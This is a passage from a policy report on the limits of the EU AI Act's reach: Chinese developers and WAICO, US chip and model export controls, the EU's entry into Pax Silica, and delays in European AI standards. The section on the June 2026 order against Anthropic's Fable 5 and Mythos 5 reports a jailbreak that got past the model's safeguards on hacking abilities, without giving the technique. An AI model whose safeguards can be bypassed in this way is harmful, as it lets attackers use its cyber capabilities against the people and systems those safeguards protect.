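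DeepSeek's app had by then disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still reach the website, at least for a time, and anyone could download the R1 model. An Italian company that ran R1 on its own servers would send no customer data to China, so the Garante's main complaint would not apply.

In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China. Going through the app stores is a practical way to reach a foreign company. Apple and Google have a lot to lose in Europe even if DeepSeek does not, and the app loses most of its new users without their stores.

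Another Italian case had a better result. The country's competition and consumer protection authority opened an investigation in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. This was a change for DeepSeek, which had refused to recognise European jurisdiction a year earlier. But on-screen warnings are easy to add, and they don't reach people who use the model through another company's product.

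None of these authorities used the AI Act's rules for models. Their cases suggest that the Commission could get some cooperation from a Chinese company that wants European users for its own app. They give much less reason to expect cooperation from a company that only publishes a model's parameters.

### Whether Chinese developers follow the Code

Major Chinese developers were unsurprisingly absent from the Code's first list of signatories. A developer with an open model below the threshold had to produce only a copyright policy and a training summary, so it would have gained little by signing.

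A company can follow the Code's safety chapter without signing it, but outsiders could hardly confirm this because they don't see the model reports. There is some evidence that Chinese developers accept similar ideas. Zhipu AI, a developer in Beijing, joined American and European companies in voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework that covers biological threats, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

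Those dangers are similar to the Code's four. But the Seoul commitments came more than a year before the Code, and the Shanghai framework came out in the same month. The similarity therefore more likely comes from international discussion among safety researchers than from European influence on China.

### What China offers other countries

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation. The plan calls for more computing infrastructure in developing countries, open-source cooperation, shared safety testing and a leading role for the United Nations.

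Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes President Xi Jinping presenting WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of a proposal Xi had made in 2023. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

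By November, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's formal acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where Iranian officials asked for affordable access to models and computing power. By late 2026, WAICO had members and a headquarters city but had not yet built a record of practical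 work.

WAICO's planned work is mostly practical help. 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which carries a report from Chinese state television, puts training, technical cooperation and joint research first. WAICO would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects and support the UN. According to the same report, membership will not unnecessarily limit a country's AI development. The agreement's aims include safe and ethical AI, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, but neither source describes anything like the EU's requirement to test dangerous models.

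Low prices may draw more governments to Chinese AI than any agreement. When DeepSeek launched R1, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1 model. Governments can also run open-weight models on their own computers and adapt them to local languages. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen to build a model covering South-East Asian languages. China also promotes digital connections and technical cooperation with developing countries under its "Digital Silk Road" programme, according to the University of Turku.

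### Whether China displaces the EU

*Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's The Business Times, argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. This could happen through purchasing. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and builds its services around them has a reason to avoid any law that its supplier doesn't meet. A European-style requirement for detailed test results could then force the ministry to give up a system that already works.

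So far there is more evidence of governments combining European and Chinese approaches than of them choosing one. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws in late 2025 that, like the EU's, sort uses of AI by risk, and both joined WAICO in 2026. A country can base its legislation on European ideas and still use Chinese models in its hospitals. CERRE finds that Chinese policy supports global governance under the UN but does not expressly call for the same rules everywhere. Beijing therefore has little reason to object to a law like Kazakhstan's or Vietnam's unless the law keeps Chinese products out.

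The EU has less freedom to combine them. Philenews' *Κίνα προς ΕΕ* relays a report by the news site Rapporteur that China had offered the Commission a place in WAICO. A Commission spokesman denied that the Commission had received any official invitation, according to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*. Both accounts could be true if the offer was informal. No EU country has joined WAICO. The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in summer 2026, and Philenews adds that Washington had reportedly planned to warn Pax Silica participants that they could not belong to both.

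Chinese officials could use the EU's decision to join Pax Silica against it in developing countries. In November 2026, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the alliance an "exclusive small circle" and said that a few countries should not set the terms of AI governance. The criticism is aimed at Washington, but the EU belongs to the same alliance. European diplomats promoting the AI Act could more easily answer this criticism if they could offer poorer countries computing power or training as well as rules.

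### Where China could be a partner

China and the EU could work together on labelling AI-generated content without agreeing about much else. Both already require marks that software can read. A shared technical format would let newspapers and platforms in either place detect pictures made with the other's tools. Developers would have one less reason to maintain separate systems, and other governments could adopt the format without copying the rest of either law.

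Testing open models matters more for safety. Once a developer in Hangzhou publishes a dangerous model's parameters, the Commission can't recall them. Chinese officials can press the developer before it publishes, and they have a reason to, because criminals could use the model in China as easily as in Germany. An agreement to test before release whether the most capable open models can help with weapons and cyberattacks would give Europe protection that the AI Act can't secure alone.

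Cooperating on AI safety would require China to restrain an industry it is trying to expand. CERRE interprets Chinese policy as treating risk regulation as secondary and open-source AI as a way to spread the technology through the economy and abroad. Chinese officials might also use pre-release tests to extend political censorship, which European governments could hardly endorse. Any agreement to cooperate would therefore have to specify which dangers it covers.

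China's public support for safety doesn't yet amount to such an agreement. Its chatbot rules don't clearly cover a company that only publishes model parameters for users abroad, and its framework on severe risks is only advisory. If China required developers to test their most capable open models for weapons and cyberattack risks before release, the EU would gain more safety than it could by fining DeepSeek, but the gain would come from a Chinese rule rather than an EU one.

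## How export controls decide which AI Europe has left to regulate

The AI Act's safety duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act also covers AI systems run from abroad if people use their output in the EU. Neither rule helps when a foreign government forbids a developer to serve Europeans. The developer then has no European release to evaluate or report on, and the AI Office can't restrict its product or threaten its sales in the EU.

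A developer that chooses to withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did, gives up European customers. In the earlier worked example, the prospect of losing €1.5 billion a year in margin kept the developer from leaving. An official in Washington who blocks a model on security grounds does not bear that loss. The size of the European market is Brussels' main source of leverage over companies, but it has much less influence on a government. A government can withhold the chips that train and run models, or the finished model itself.

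### The chip rule that divided the EU

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on who could buy advanced AI chips. It let buyers in 18 close partner countries import them almost freely. Ten of those countries were EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. The other 17 members, among them Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in a second group, with a limit on chip imports for each country. China and Russia were in a third group that could buy almost none.

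The limit was 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country through 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, counts for 15,824 units, which gives:

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

xAI had installed twice that number in a single data centre in Memphis in 2024. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and companies that met American security conditions could import more. Still, a company planning a large data centre had a reason to choose Munich over Warsaw, although both cities belong to the same single market. Virkkunen and Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, objected on the day the rule came out and said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits.

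The rule would also have required developers to get a licence before sending a closed model's parameters to most countries outside the favoured group, if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have restricted where developers could store the parameters, but people in Warsaw could still have used the model over the internet.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That left the older controls, which began in October 2022 and target China, certain other countries and companies with headquarters there. Under these controls, EU companies can generally import advanced American chips without an individual licence. The administration has since loosened the controls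 on China too. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The EU has only a political promise on AI chips. The transatlantic joint statement of August 2025 includes a European plan to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. In return, the United States promised only to try to ease these exports once the EU had adopted security requirements in line with American ones. The Commission told member states that the statement guarantees access to advanced semiconductors, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It also planned to ask Washington to confirm this, which suggests it was less certain of the guarantee than it sounded.

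### How little computing power Europe has

Most published estimates of each region's share of AI computing power are based on a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI released in 2025. In that dataset, the United States had about 75% of the supercomputers' combined performance and China about 15%. Economists at the US Federal Reserve used the same data to estimate the EU's share at just under 5%.

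These numbers are rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and companies do not announce every data centre. The dataset also counts machines by location, so an American-owned data centre in Sweden would add to the European share. But correcting for these problems would not close the gap between 5% and 75%.

Europe's 5% share of computing power has little bearing on whether the AI Act binds OpenAI, which can sell to Europeans from servers anywhere. The share would matter if OpenAI stopped selling in Europe, because Europe would struggle to train a replacement quickly and to run it for all the people and companies that had used the American model.

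### ASML and the limits of Dutch leverage

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, sells machines that print with it. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make Nvidia's leading chips, so a data centre in Texas that runs on those chips also depends on ASML.

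In theory, the Dutch government could refuse export licences for new machines until Washington guaranteed Europeans access to chips and models. American developers would hardly notice at first, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would affect them sooner.

But ASML could not hold out alone. It makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, and the American government could block their export. Neither side would then have new machines. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea, which buy many of the machines and have no quarrel with Europe, would suffer first, and ASML would sell less to its most important customers.

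Brussels also does not control the decision. EU law provides a common list of sensitive goods, but national governments grant most export licences. The Dutch cabinet would have to put the country's largest technology company at risk in a dispute over, for example, an AI model used mainly by German and French businesses. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

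Such a conflict can spread quickly, as the Dutch government learned in 2025. In September it issued an order giving it control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

So far, Washington has used ASML's position more than Europe has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept the company's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 and has restricted exports of some older machines since 2023. A Dutch threat against the United States over the temporary loss of one AI model would be hard to believe. It would be more credible if Washington cut off chips for years, because Europe would then have less to lose.

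### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. That evening the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 available. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

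Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block its strongest hacking abilities.

Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past these safeguards, but the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked the abilities in only one instance, and that it would draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government had not restricted those models. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

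The Commerce Department acted under its export-control powers, though public accounts do not name the exact provision. It may have used its power to tell a single company by letter that a product needs an export licence, as it did in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule explains how export controls could apply to a French engineer in San Francisco.

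Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It went further than the abandoned diffusion rule, which had restricted transferring a model's parameters but not using the model from abroad. Older Commerce Department guidance treats remote use of software as a service rather than an export, so Anthropic might have had grounds to challenge the order in court.

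### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

Bradford's condition of non-divisibility explains the worldwide shutdown better than the wording of the order does. A developer can apply a European rule only to traffic from Europe, but it cannot tell from an internet address whether a user in Chicago is American or Canadian. Fable 5 was also running inside other companies' software, where Anthropic might not know who the users were. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality that evening, so it applied the restriction to everybody. Within hours, and perhaps without intending to, Washington had brought about the single worldwide practice that the Brussels effect is supposed to produce.

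Such an order can also cost more than an EU fine. If the illustrative developer with a yearly margin of €10 billion had to switch off everything it sells for 18 days, it would lose:

10,000 × 18 / 365 ≈ €493 million

That is about four-fifths of the €600 million maximum fine, and the loss begins at once, whereas the developer can contest a fine for years. Anthropic's actual loss was probably much smaller relative to its size, because customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. But every developer now has to account for this risk. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning.

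### Whether the order made anyone safer

On its face, the order was a safety measure. A government learned that a model's safeguards might fail and took the model out of use until it was satisfied or changed its mind. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, speculated that people worried about existential risk from AI might welcome the order for slowing development.

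The order was poorly targeted, though, because it did not bar Americans, and an American criminal with the jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut off everyone. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed, an attacker could switch to it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, but the government published nothing to refute it.

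Some observers suspected another motive. In February 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Ball could not tell whether the export order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and he found it absurd that an administration willing to sell AI chips to China would keep the best models from Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for advertising the danger of its own product. Officials may have had a real concern and acted on it more readily because the company was Anthropic.

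### What Brussels could not have done

In June 2026 the Commission had no power to enforce the AI Act against a model developer. Even in September it would have needed evidence before it could demand safeguards or restrict the model, and Anthropic would have had the right to defend itself. The Commission's decision would also have covered only the EU, so a user in Brazil and Anthropic's French engineer in California would have kept access.

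These procedures address Anthropic's main complaint. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The EU's process comes closer to that than a letter without details does. It is also slower, and a few weeks could have mattered if the jailbreak had been as serious as Washington feared.

The Commission could not have reversed the American order, because the AI Act lets it restrict or recall a model but not force a developer to supply one. A software company in Lyon that had built Fable 5 into its product lost the model overnight, no matter how carefully Anthropic had prepared the documents that Article 53 requires. The company could switch to another American model or download a Chinese one that the AI Office can barely supervise. If American controls become frequent, European companies may move towards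 the models that the EU is least able to regulate.

### The model that European officials could not test

Europe had already faced a milder version of this problem in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model while the European Commission was still waiting for access.

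Here the developer imposed the restriction, which the Code of Practice also recognises as a remedy. But the fewer Europeans receive such a model, the weaker the AI Office's claim to examine it, so European officials depended on what Anthropic chose to tell them and whatever the British were willing to share. A hospital in Lyon is still exposed to the software flaws that the model can find, whether or not anyone in France can use the model.

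Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information about, and access to, any model that falls under the Act. That power would not settle whether the Act covers a model offered only in the United States. Anthropic could argue that it had never placed the model on the EU market and so owed the AI Office nothing.

### How Europe could secure access

What a new American ban would do depends a great deal on what Europeans already have in their possession.

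| What Europeans rely on | Effect of a new American ban | What the AI Office could still supervise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips already in European data centres | They keep working, perhaps without support or spare parts | Any model that runs on them and is on the EU market |
| Chips on order | Deliveries stop | Existing models, but fewer new European ones |
| A closed model on the developer's servers | Access can end the same evening | The developer's past conduct, but no current service |
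| An American open model, already downloaded | The copy keeps working, without new versions | Little, since the developer cannot recall the copy |
| A closed European model | It keeps running, though a successor may lack chips | Both the model and its developer |

The table favours European models, and politicians have moved in that direction. At a summit in Paris in December 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. Six heads of state or government and eight companies, including Mistral, ASML, Airbus and SAP, signed a joint commitment there, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Regeringskansliet's *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft* (2026), a Swedish government notice, dates the signing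 to 2 December.

Mistral and ASML, its largest shareholder since 2025, promised computing infrastructure in Europe for training and running advanced models. The page of the Élysée's *Joint declaration* (2026) also lists EFAI, a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" that governments launched the same day. SEMI Europe (2026), the chip industry's association, notes that the Commission is also preparing a fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies, and that in June it published plans for European cloud services and AI data centres.

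Europe seems to have far to go. At the Paris summit, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, less than a tenth of what the EU plans to spend on American chips. Those purchases are also a weakness in the plan, because European developers who train models on Nvidia's chips will still need Washington's permission to buy the next generation. The eight companies themselves estimate that their projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy by 2030–2035, but they have yet to carry those projects out.

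A European frontier developer would be the easiest for the AI Office to supervise, because its staff, servers and most of its assets would be inside the EU. But Brussels might not be strict with it. Mistral and Airbus have already asked for a pause in the AI Act, and governments that had paid for a European champion would not want the Commission to delay its models.

Others would rather secure access to American models than copy them. American developers need electricity, sites for data centres and paying customers, and Europe can offer all of these in exchange for a promise of access to their models. This is cheaper than developing comparable models, and it keeps the best models on the European market, where the AI Act applies. Trade policy could support this approach, for example by making chip purchases conditional on access to models.

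The June order exposes a weakness in this approach because it applied to people by nationality. A French company would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had been running on a server in France, and Anthropic could not have sold it an exemption. A useful promise of access would have to come from the American government, in a form that its national security officials could not override with a letter. Local data centres help mainly by giving American companies a reason to lobby Washington on Europe's behalf.

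Another proposal is for Europe to pool its leverage with other middle powers. The Netherlands has ASML, and Germany makes the optics for ASML's machines. South Korea produces most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. Each of these countries would be foolish to threaten the United States alone, but together they could ask for guaranteed access to chips and models, and perhaps for safety commitments. But Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, and Washington could offer any one country in the group a better deal for staying out.

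None of these plans would have restored Fable 5 within 18 days. A company's cheapest protection was to keep a second supplier ready, and OpenAI's models would have been good enough for most tasks. That protection disappears if Washington restricts every American frontier model. Building European capacity is then the only response that does not require American consent in the short run, as long as the chips are already in Europe. It is also the slowest response, so it makes most sense if Europe also tries to buy access in the meantime.

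### Pax Silica

The United States leads the existing alliance on AI supply chains, Pax Silica. It launched the alliance in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI among friendly countries, and above all to reduce their dependence on China. SEMI Europe reports that China restricted its exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, in the same period.

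France resisted EU membership of Pax Silica. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that Paris thought the initiative was an attempt to colonise Europe and contradicted the EU's own plans for technological sovereignty. In March 2026 member states failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* named France as the country that would have voted against. French diplomats replied that seven other members had taken the same position, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join.

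Supporters of membership argued that Europe does not make enough advanced chips to manage alone and would do better to influence the rules as a member. They also feared that the US would deal with European governments one by one, as it had begun to do. Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own. Opponents expected membership to tie Europe to American technology and export policy.

The member states approved the EU's participation in Pax Silica on 3 June without further discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). On paper, the terms gave the sceptics much of what they had asked for. The declaration is not legally binding, leaves the EU's regulatory autonomy intact, and does not affect European rules on export controls or foreign investment. The Commission also has to consult the member states before Pax Silica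 meetings.

A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign the Pax Silica declaration, 11 days into the ban on foreigners using Fable 5, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026). The EU joined an American alliance for trusted technology partners while the American government was treating every European as a security risk. The Commission had asked for guarantees about chips, but its statement to the member states contained no comparable demand about models. Its public notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), describes new opportunities for European business and does not mention the ban.

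The alliance grew quickly. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Financial Times report that Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and other new members would bring the total to 24. Kazakhstan also belongs to China's WAICO, so Washington has not managed to make countries choose between the two. Tao quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University, who warned that Europe might have to buy more American products and accept American rules that apply outside the United States. Chinese state media have an interest in discouraging European membership, but French officials had made a similar argument.

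### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 Washington tried to widen Pax Silica into a general pact on economic security. On 15 November the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

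In the declaration, which the local news site Tulsa Today reprinted, the signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies include software, materials and knowledge whose theft or misuse could give hostile actors a serious advantage or endanger the signatories' security. Critical infrastructure covers ports, energy, communications and digital platforms. Five proposed working groups would cover areas such as supply chains, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which for some participants means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

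The declaration leaves all practical matters to the working groups. It creates no binding duties and provides no money, according to Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*. It also contains no shared list of controlled technologies and no joint system of export restrictions against China, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 points out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

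Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists these unclear definitions among the European objections, along with the word "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's regulatory autonomy. The AI Act gives the last concern some substance, even though the declaration isn't binding. The parameters of a frontier model would fit the declaration's description of sensitive technology. If the AI Office demanded access to them, American officials could call this a security risk and cite a definition that the EU had accepted. The group on "pro-innovation" policy could also become a place to press for lighter regulation.

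The declaration could not change the Act or stop the Commission from enforcing it. It would, however, add to the political pressure on the Commission, which already has to consider American tariffs before it opens a case. But if the EU stays out, the ten signatories can shape the working groups without it. Key4biz sees some value for Europe in shared information about weak points in the supply chain, but warns that without its own factories and data centres, Europe might help to secure a supply chain that others control.

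In mid-November the Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within the week. No signature by any of the four appears to have become public by early December.

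## How competition over technical standards affects the EU's influence

The AI Act requires companies that sell in Europe to manage risks and use suitable data, but it gives their engineers no test for when they have done enough. Technical standards supply that detail. Companies often follow the same standard in many countries, so the people who write it can influence practice well beyond Europe. *Can the European Union Influence Global Standard-Setting in AI?*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, adds that standards can shift the cost of compliance onto those who have to adopt other people's rules.

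### From a legal duty to a standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

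A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. National bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties the standard covers, and an authority that suspects a breach has to prove otherwise. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

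Article 9 requires the Madrid firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The firm must also test the program against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. But Article 9 doesn't specify how large a gap between the program's error rates for men and women would be unacceptable, or who in the firm should decide. A draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, should turn these duties into a procedure the firm can follow and an auditor can check.

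ISO 31000, the existing international standard on risk management, would not have served the purpose of Article 9. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's own objectives. A firm could follow it and worry mainly about being sued for discrimination, whereas Article 9 is concerned with harm to the applicant who loses a job. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop two key standards, including the one on risk, jointly with the international bodies.

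So far only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a company needs to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EVS, Estonia's standards body, links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system to include the risk management described in Article 9. The Madrid firm therefore has an official standard for its quality management system, but does not yet have one for the risk management that system must include.

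### Why the standards are late

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first citation came 41 months after the request.

Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, attributes the delays in the AI standards to their number and complexity, the limited resources of the standards bodies, and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. The Commission also asked for standards in areas that had no established practice. But delays are common in EU product law. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

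In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up JTC 21's work by letting it publish a standard without the second vote if the public enquiry had gone well, and by asking it to set up small groups to finish the drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They had already postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the shortcut exceptional and temporary. If JTC 21 uses it, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

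In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, Luxembourg, 2026) still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality as drafts. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they were still in development in October.

The European Union's Omnibus lists late standards among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, because the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they were not. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension. If the risk management standard appears in autumn 2027, the Madrid firm will have only weeks to apply it.

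The delay also weakens the EU's influence abroad. A foreign company that wanted to copy European practice on high-risk AI could read the Act, but until the summer of 2026 it had no European standard to follow. An international standard on managing AI had been available since December 2023.

### Who writes the European standards

Many members of JTC 21, the European committee writing AI standards, work for companies, some of them foreign. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, names Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM and China's Huawei among the companies deeply involved in writing AI standards. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the group's figures for the committee. Of its 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Almost a quarter of these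 78, fewer than 20 people, worked for American companies.

That is too few to outvote anyone, and the national bodies cast the votes in any case. But companies can pay experts to attend meetings for years, while a trade union or charity may struggle to send one person. A few persistent experts can strongly influence the wording in a committee that works by consensus. The campaign group says this produces permissive standards that could severely weaken the Act. It published that warning before JTC 21 had finished EN 18286, so it was better placed to judge who was taking part than to judge the standards they would produce.

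The Commission has some protection against this. According to the French AI news site ActuIA, the Commission's draft request in December 2022 left out ETSI, a third European standards body in which companies vote directly. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can also refuse to cite a weak standard, although a refusal would be awkward after so many delays.

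Outsiders cannot easily check whether that protection works. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents containing them. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that rules with legal effect should come from an open process. In a 2026 letter, the Ombudsman praised the Commission's cooperation but found that important questions about transparency remained. On 27 November she asked for more openness, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

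### The rival venues

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. It finds that companies are unsure which ones to follow. A few organisations matter more than the rest.

| Organisation | Who decides | Best-known work on AI | Effect under the AI Act |
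| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies in Europe | EN 18286 on quality management | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites a standard |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies worldwide | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | None, unless CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard and the Commission cites it |
| NIST | The US government | AI Risk Management Framework | None |
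| ITU | Governments, with companies taking part | Technical recommendations, including on video surveillance | None |

ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, SC 42. According to Portail Qualité, by July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, while the European committee JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. The American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat, which organises the work and has to stay neutral. Each participating country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can pass a standard alone, and EU countries have many votes if they agree. Countries that send many experts and propose many drafts usually have more say over what the committee discusses.

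ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. An outside auditor can certify the result. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates for some of their services. The certificate is useful to customers outside the EU, but it brings no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's, so it requested a separate standard, EN 18286.

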